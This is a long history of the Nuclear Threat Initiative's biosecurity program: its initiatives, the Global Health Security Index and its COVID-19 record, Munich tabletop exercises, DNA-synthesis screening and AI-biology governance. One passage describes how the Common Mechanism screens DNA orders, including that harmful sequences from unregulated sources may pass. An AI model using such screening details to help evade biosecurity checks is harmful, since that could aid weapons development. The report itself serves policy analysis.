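Jake Jordan, a chemical engineer who had spent almost a decade supporting DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, joined NTI in 2018. In an interview with NTI (2026), he recalled helping to start and lead the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative. NTI launched it on 29 October 2018 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with specialists in fields ranging from genomics and virology to research funding and scientific publishing. They believed that biotechnology was advancing faster than governments could oversee it, so the initiative looked for safeguards that scientists, companies and investors could adopt themselves.

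The participants took forward several proposals. Funders could set standards for identifying the risks of the research they pay for, and insurers could reward laboratories that reduce those risks. Biotechnology investors could have financial incentives to improve biosecurity, and careful institutions could earn a seal of approval. Another proposal was a universal platform to prevent illicit gene synthesis.

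In January 2020 NTI and the World Economic Forum published a report that proposed standardized screening of DNA orders and a new international body to support it. Moniz argued for the plan at the forum's meeting in Davos. Companies make DNA to order, so a customer might obtain the genes of a dangerous virus without having a sample of it. Founders Pledge noted that no law required these companies to screen out dangerous orders. A company that screens voluntarily bears a cost that a careless competitor avoids, which is a reason to hold them all to one standard. Jordan left NTI in 2020, before the work led to a screening tool.

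NTI also worked on the risk that states would build biological weapons. NTI's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) describes an arrangement with the UN's disarmament office that let private donors contribute to a reserve fund for the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI pledged only $50,000, but the treaty's annual budget was just about $1.5 million by NTI's figures, and money arrived so unevenly that the UN struggled to keep its staff on full-year contracts.

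In February 2019, before the Munich Security Conference, NTI and two partners ran an exercise for senior officials about a deliberate attack. In the scenario, drug-resistant plague broke out in a country experiencing civil unrest, in an area that a terrorist organization had recently left. The exercise exposed gaps in how health and security officials shared information and worked out who was responsible, and the participants disagreed about how to close them. NTI's report on the exercise called on the UN Secretary-General's office to appoint a standing facilitator or unit for such events.

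The Global Biosecurity Dialogue, a series of meetings that NTI began in London in June 2018, had a more concrete result. The second meeting, in Addis Ababa in May 2019, drew more than 80 officials and other participants from 43 countries and from international and private organizations. There the African Union Commission launched a biosafety and biosecurity initiative for Africa CDC to carry out. NTI credits the dialogue with the launch. Founders Pledge reported that the initiative hired its first full-time employee in 2020.

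### How the GHS Index worked

WHO already had the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess countries that volunteer. By mid-October 2017, only 39 countries had published their evaluations, according to NTI (2017). Open Philanthropy objected in *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Planning Grant for Global Health Security Index* (2017) that countries could score well on the evaluation while being unprepared for a pandemic. It wanted an independent index, less exposed to political pressure, that would embarrass governments into spending more, but it was unsure whether enough public data existed to build one.

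NTI built the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist's publisher. Cameron led the project with Jennifer Nuzzo of Johns Hopkins and Leo Abruzzese of the Economist Intelligence Unit. In the pilot, the partners drafted a framework and collected data from four countries. They then extended the work to 195 countries and released the first edition in October 2019.

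The index has six categories. Three cover preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks. The others cover the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider political and economic risks that could weaken a response. An international panel of experts advised on what to measure. According to the GHS Index's *International Panel of Experts*, the panel met in London in 2017 to discuss which capacities belonged in each category, and again in 2019 for an exercise on weighting the scores. A country with good laboratories and poor hospitals will rank higher or lower depending on how much weight each gets. The final scores run from 0 to 100.

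Relying on public information let the partners assess countries that had never agreed to a review, and let anyone check the evidence. NTI expected this openness to make governments more accountable and to help donors see where money was most needed. But a published plan shows what a government intends to do, and may be weak evidence that its staff can carry it out. A country may also score lower than it deserves if it doesn't publish everything it does.

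The average score in the first edition was 40.2, and the average for health systems' capacity to handle an epidemic was only 26.4. Three-quarters of countries scored low on the indicators related to catastrophic biological risks, and their greatest weakness was a lack of oversight of dual-use research. The partners concluded that no country was fully prepared. They also found that most had not shown that their most important capacities would work in a crisis, and had not budgeted money to fill the gaps.

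### COVID-19 as a test of the index

COVID-19 emerged within months. The United States ranked first in the index, but by the end of 2020 close to 350,000 Americans had died of the disease. The country had about 4 percent of the world's people and about 20 percent of its reported deaths. In *A Year Like No Other*, NTI's annual report for 2020, the co-chairs wrote that "having a good toolbox does not ensure effective use of those tools". They thought the American losses showed the importance of leadership, clear planning and a prompt response.

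The reply is reasonable, because a score for laboratories and plans cannot predict what a president or a governor will do. But accepting it means admitting that the index has a serious limitation. Open Philanthropy had wanted a new index because unprepared countries could do well in WHO's evaluation, yet the new index gave its highest rank to a country that coped badly.

Because one country's experience proves little, researchers compared scores with outcomes across many countries. Enoch Abbey and colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2020 that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, handled the early pandemic. Such early comparisons can mislead because rich countries, which tend to score well, also keep better records of deaths and have older populations, in which COVID-19 kills a larger share of those infected. A poor country with a young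 population and few death certificates can therefore appear to have done better than it did.

Later studies tried to correct for these differences, with mixed results. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) examined 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It found that age structure explained nearly half of the variation in how often infections were fatal. Even after adjusting for such factors, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

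Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a result more favorable to the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (2023). They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), which include COVID-19 deaths not recorded as such. They compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure, and also accounted for national income. On this measure, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, but the result did not hold when the team used estimates from WHO or The Economist instead. Some of the paper's co-authors, including Nuzzo and several NTI staff, had helped build the index.

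The index is therefore a weak guide to how many people a pandemic will kill, and even the best evidence for it depends on whose death estimates one uses. It can still show governments and donors where capacity is missing. NTI and its partners began a second edition, with new measures that drew on the pandemic.

### COVID-Local and Cameron's departure

In the spring of 2020, American mayors and county officials had to decide when to close and reopen businesses, with little federal guidance. Within a few weeks, NTI, the Center for Global Development and a Georgetown University health security center wrote a COVID-19 "Frontline Guide" for them. They published it on a website called COVID-Local, with help from the data company Talus Analytics. The guide set out seven objectives for a community's response. Officials could assess their progress toward these objectives, see which actions to take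 next, and use a set of measures to decide when to move to another phase of reopening. In May, Open Philanthropy gave NTI $500,000 for its COVID-19 work. Good Ventures expected that this work might include the site.

Jenny Durkan, the mayor of Seattle, praised the framework for helping local leaders make informed decisions. NTI also reported that the site had assessed 26,000 pandemic policies from all 50 states, hundreds of counties and 68 countries. NTI did not report how many communities followed the guide or whether they had fewer infections as a result.

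During the pandemic, Cameron also appeared often on television and radio, and she wrote in the *Washington Post* about her former White House office for global health security and biodefense, which the Trump administration had disbanded. In early 2021 the Biden administration asked her to rebuild the office, as *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Joan Rohlfing* announced, and she left NTI after almost four years.

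## From Hamburg's return to the present division, 2021–2026

In February 2021 Hamburg, who had started the program twenty years earlier, replaced Cameron and became interim vice president. The Biden administration also hired several of NTI's other senior experts, and according to NTI's *2021 Annual Report*, NTI filled the gaps with promotions and new staff. In December NTI and its partners released the second edition of the GHS Index, which again found every country unprepared for a future pandemic.

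The next permanent head was Jaime Yassif, the former Open Philanthropy officer who had come to NTI to work on catastrophic risks. *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography for a congressional hearing that December, still lists her as a senior fellow. She then became senior director and, in 2022, vice president. NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* is undated, but NTI was using her new title by October 2022. According to NTI's staff page *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, she held the post until the end of 2025. Under her, most of the program's new projects dealt with the misuse of biotechnology.

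### The Munich exercises and the monkeypox rumors

NTI had run a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference every year since 2019. Participants in these exercises talk through an invented crisis to find out where real arrangements would fail. In March 2021, 19 senior leaders and experts met online to discuss an outbreak of an unusual strain of monkeypox in the fictional country of Brinia. In the scenario, terrorists had caused the outbreak with a virus engineered in a poorly secured laboratory, and over 18 months more than three billion people fell ill and 270 million died.

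NTI published the recommendations that November. They included better international warning of pandemics, national plans to trigger early action, a new global body to reduce the risks of biotechnology, and a fund to help countries prepare. NTI was already planning the new body and had called for new funding in the 2019 index, so the exercise was more useful for winning support for these ideas than for testing them. The World Bank created a Pandemic Fund in 2022. In its *2022 Annual Report*, NTI claimed an "instrumental role" in the fund's conception and launch.

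The exercise's fictional outbreak began on 15 May 2022. In early May 2022, real monkeypox cases began to appear in countries where the virus did not normally circulate, and social media users took NTI's report as proof that someone had planned the outbreak. *‘The Next Pandemic’* (Cohen and Decker, 2022) traced how the claim spread. Links to the exercise began to circulate widely on 19 May, and within four days users had shared them more than 30,000 times. The Russian state outlet RT and the American broadcaster Glenn Beck both drew attention to the exercise. Conspiracy theorists had earlier made the same claim about Event 201, a coronavirus exercise held shortly before COVID-19 emerged.

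NTI published a reply on 24 May, according to HKBU Fact Check (2022). It called the timing "purely a coincidence" and said it had chosen monkeypox from several options offered by expert advisers. It wanted a virus unlike the one that causes COVID-19, so that participants would think about different problems. Monkeypox was also a known danger, with an outbreak in Nigeria since 2017 and cases found in both Britain and the United States in 2021. NTI saw no compelling evidence that anyone had engineered the strain then spreading.

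*Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* (2022), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, also found no evidence of a plan. By 10 August, WHO had counted 27,814 confirmed cases and 11 deaths, or about one death in 2,500 cases. The exercise's invented strain killed about one patient in eleven. The two outbreaks had little in common apart from the name of the virus and the starting month. Some resemblance is hard to avoid, because an exercise is useful only if experts think its pathogen could cause a real outbreak. NTI reported that the rumors had made it a target of harassment.

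By then NTI had already held its 2022 exercise, in which attackers infected cattle with an engineered strain of Akhmeta virus that spread to people and killed more than 120 million. The fictional governments struggled to establish where the virus had come from, a problem familiar from COVID-19. WHO is well equipped to investigate natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks, but neither arrangement clearly covers an outbreak of unknown origin. NTI proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the Secretary-General's office to investigate such outbreaks. At the end of 2022, NTI was still seeking support for the proposal from governments.

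### How the Common Mechanism checks a DNA order

NTI's work with the World Economic Forum produced the Common Mechanism, free software that companies can use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. NTI estimated that about one in five orders went unscreened. It published the original proposal in 2020 and later that year assembled a group of experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, who guided the design until 2023.

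*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes software that examines any order for a string of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA.

1. The software compares the order with statistical profiles of sequences known to produce toxins or help pathogens cause disease. Each profile captures what a family of related sequences has in common, so it can also recognize altered versions. The software always flags a match to a regulated toxin.
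2. It searches public databases for the organism whose DNA or proteins most closely match the order, then checks whether that organism is on an international control list. If the closest match is a regulated virus, the software flags the order.
3. If the closest match is a regulated organism other than a virus, such as a bacterium, the software checks whether the gene is known to be harmless. It clears genes for basic cell processes that thousands of bacterial species share.
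4. A few orders remain, for genes from regulated organisms that nobody has identified as either harmful or harmless. The company decides whether to investigate these.

A person reviews each flagged order. Dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless ones, so the third step reduces false alarms to keep the reviewer's workload manageable. The designers also reduced false alarms by using only sequences from pathogens and toxins that governments regulate. A harmful sequence from any other source may therefore pass, although companies can add their own databases.

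Other design choices addressed companies' reasons for not screening. Expert staff and commercial software are expensive, and the price of DNA keeps falling, so screening takes up a growing share of a company's costs. Customers' sequences can also be valuable trade secrets. The Common Mechanism is free apart from computing time and runs on a company's own machines, so the company doesn't have to send sequences elsewhere. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told NTI that the software would "dramatically improve global biosecurity". Diggans knew the field well but was not disinterested, since Twist was part of the industry the tool would serve. Twist's chief executive later joined NTI's board.

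### Why NTI handed the tool to IBBIS

NTI never intended to run the Common Mechanism permanently. Under the 2020 proposal, an international body would maintain and promote the tool and develop global norms for screening. The existing industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had a written protocol but no full-time employees. The US government had paid for screening tools, but they came from organizations close to its defense and intelligence agencies, and export controls limited who could use them. Wheeler and colleagues argued that foreign governments and companies would find it hard to trust tools developed behind closed doors. NTI probably had a milder version of this problem because it was a Washington organization led by former American officials.

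The new body is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). During a six-month fellowship at NTI in 2021, R. Alta Charo, a law professor and bioethicist, led the first study of what it should do. In October 2022 NTI named Piers Millett executive director of IBBIS. Millett had worked for the UN on the Biological Weapons Convention and then for iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology. He started as a consultant to NTI because IBBIS did not yet legally exist. NTI had hoped to launch IBBIS in 2022, but it became a Swiss foundation in 2023 and opened publicly in Geneva in February 2024.

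IBBIS released a second version of the software, now called Commec, in July 2026. According to an IBBIS fundraising appeal, it screens a 200-letter sequence in under a second and catches more than 97 percent of dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned. Companies in the United States, Europe and China use it. IBBIS also warned in the appeal that it had no money for the next year of development. Without at least $206,000, it would stop improving the software in November 2026 and only maintain it. That sum is only about 4 percent of NTI's annual spending on biology, but IBBIS had to raise it because NTI had handed on the project.

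Free software removes one excuse for not screening, but companies can still choose not to use it. In 2024 Wheeler and colleagues wrote that no country required screening by law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws that require it. Leaders of American DNA companies, who stood to gain from a rule that also bound their competitors, signed as well. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy institute, helped organize the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

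### Standards for research funders

Research funders can ask about a project's dangers before it begins, earlier than screening can stop a dangerous order. NTI's biotechnology initiative discussed this idea in 2018, and members considered a pilot project at a London meeting in June 2022. In 2024 NTI and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development, created the International Bio Funders Compact. Signatories promise to assess the risks of the work they support, require strong safeguards for the most consequential projects, and reward applicants who follow good practice.

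In 2025 NTI brought together some of the largest private funders of biology, including Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, in a Bio Funders Forum. That December NTI published three-step guidance for funders on assessing research proposals. Like the National Academies' seven experiments of concern, the guidance relies on reviewers to predict results.

NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) credits these efforts with "a cultural shift in the global funding landscape". The participation of such large funders is an achievement, because scientists who want their money have good reason to meet their conditions. But NTI gave no examples of projects that funders had changed or refused because of the compact, which would be evidence of a cultural shift.

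### AI and biology

NTI's biological staff first took up AI as one of several new technologies. At the London meeting in 2022, they discussed a small project on the overlap between biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI. By February 2025, AI was the subject of the Munich exercise. In the scenario, an extremist group used AI tools to engineer a highly transmissible virus, which caused a devastating pandemic. The participants concluded that such misuse was a plausible near-term risk. They called for faster research on safeguards and for national AI institutes that would work on biosecurity.

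Their conclusion was the careful judgment of experienced people, but the exercise could not test whether AI would give the extremists this ability, because the scenario assumed that it could.

NTI uses the label AIxBio for the intersection of AI and the life sciences. It works in this area mainly through the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together AI companies, academic researchers, policymakers and security organizations. In June 2025, the forum released a statement calling for coordinated international action to prevent misuse. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. NTI promoted the statement that August at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention.

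One of NTI's more specific proposals is managed access, under which developers would give certain biological data and AI tools only to users they had checked. NTI and a growing number of scientists worry that unrestricted data on dangerous pathogens could help AI design new ones. The strongest reason to act early is that nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it. But biologists rely on open data, and checks could slow useful research or shut out scientists at lesser-known institutions. The proposal therefore depends on restricting only a small class of data, and on experts agreeing which data belong in it.

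In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, set up a working group on how to test what AI models can do in biology. NTI planned to include specialists from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who design or run such tests, with technical advice from the research organization SecureBio. Shared methods would let governments compare the dangers of different models, which they can't do if laboratories test their models differently. They would also provide better evidence on the question whose answer the Munich exercise had to assume.

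### New leaders in 2025 and 2026

Joan Rohlfing, who had been on NTI's staff since its founding and its president since 2010, left in June 2025 to start a company with her son that would use AI to reduce nuclear risks. In November Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the US Army, succeeded Moniz as chief executive and also became president. Yassif stopped leading the biological program at the end of the year and advised it for a time as a consultant. Turner died on 6 May 2026, long after NTI had found other donors to replace his money.

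Jake Jordan, who had helped start the biotechnology initiative in 2018, returned in March 2026 as vice president for biology. In between, he oversaw contracts for DARPA and advised Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The division's staff test promising ideas, write guidance that others can use, and bring together the people who build biotechnology and the people who govern it. "We don't run a lab, and we don't serve as regulators," Jordan told NTI.

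### The division in 2026

NTI lists six current projects under NTI | bio. Two concern AI: the global forum and a broader effort to improve the governance of AI tools for biology. The others are the biotechnology initiative, a series of biosecurity dialogues, the GHS Index, and a new index for Africa.

The Africa Health Security Index, released in 2026, continues the division's public health work. It records improvements across the continent in laboratories, disease surveillance, biosafety and biosecurity, manufacturing and emergency response. Jordan also valued it for showing where countries remain vulnerable. On 7 October, African diplomats, US officials and philanthropists met at NTI to discuss how the data could guide spending as the sources of funding for African health security changed.

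NTI's work on the Biological Weapons Convention addresses a long-standing weakness, the treaty's lack of an inspection system to check that countries comply. At a meeting of member states in August 2025, NTI proposed ways for countries to be more open about their biological research, so that others could be more confident they were complying. It also began a pilot project that uses AI to search public information for signs of illegal weapons work. Openness helps most with countries that have nothing to hide, so searching for outside evidence is a useful complement. The next major opportunity to strengthen the treaty is its review conference in 2027.

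In 2025 the division also led an American delegation to China for talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, their first in-person meeting since 2018. The two sides discussed AI, DNA synthesis and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. In a joint statement, they called for compulsory screening of DNA orders and for international standards to guard against mirror life. Neither delegation spoke for its government. Their agreement on compulsory screening still matters, because a rule in one country would do little if customers could order from the other.

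All this work had to fit into a budget that had hardly grown. The table uses the spending figures that NTI published for 2022 and 2025.

| Program | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Biological Policy and Programs | $4,803,453 | $4,848,646 |
| Nuclear Materials Security | $2,747,598 | $3,211,467 |
| Global Nuclear Policy Program | $2,328,560 | $3,623,940 |
| FutureSafe (AI and emerging technology) | not listed | $851,168 |
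| All NTI spending | $19,440,424 | $23,189,144 |

Biology's share of the total fell from 25 percent to 21 percent. Biology was still NTI's largest single program in 2025, but the two nuclear programs together spent $6,835,407. In 2022 biology had almost matched their combined spending. Much of NTI's growth since then went to nuclear policy and communications, which each gained more than $1 million a year.

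The separate AI program, FutureSafe, accounted for 4 percent of spending in 2025. That figure probably understates NTI's AI spending, since NTI | bio runs the AIxBio forum and presumably pays for at least some of it from the biological budget.
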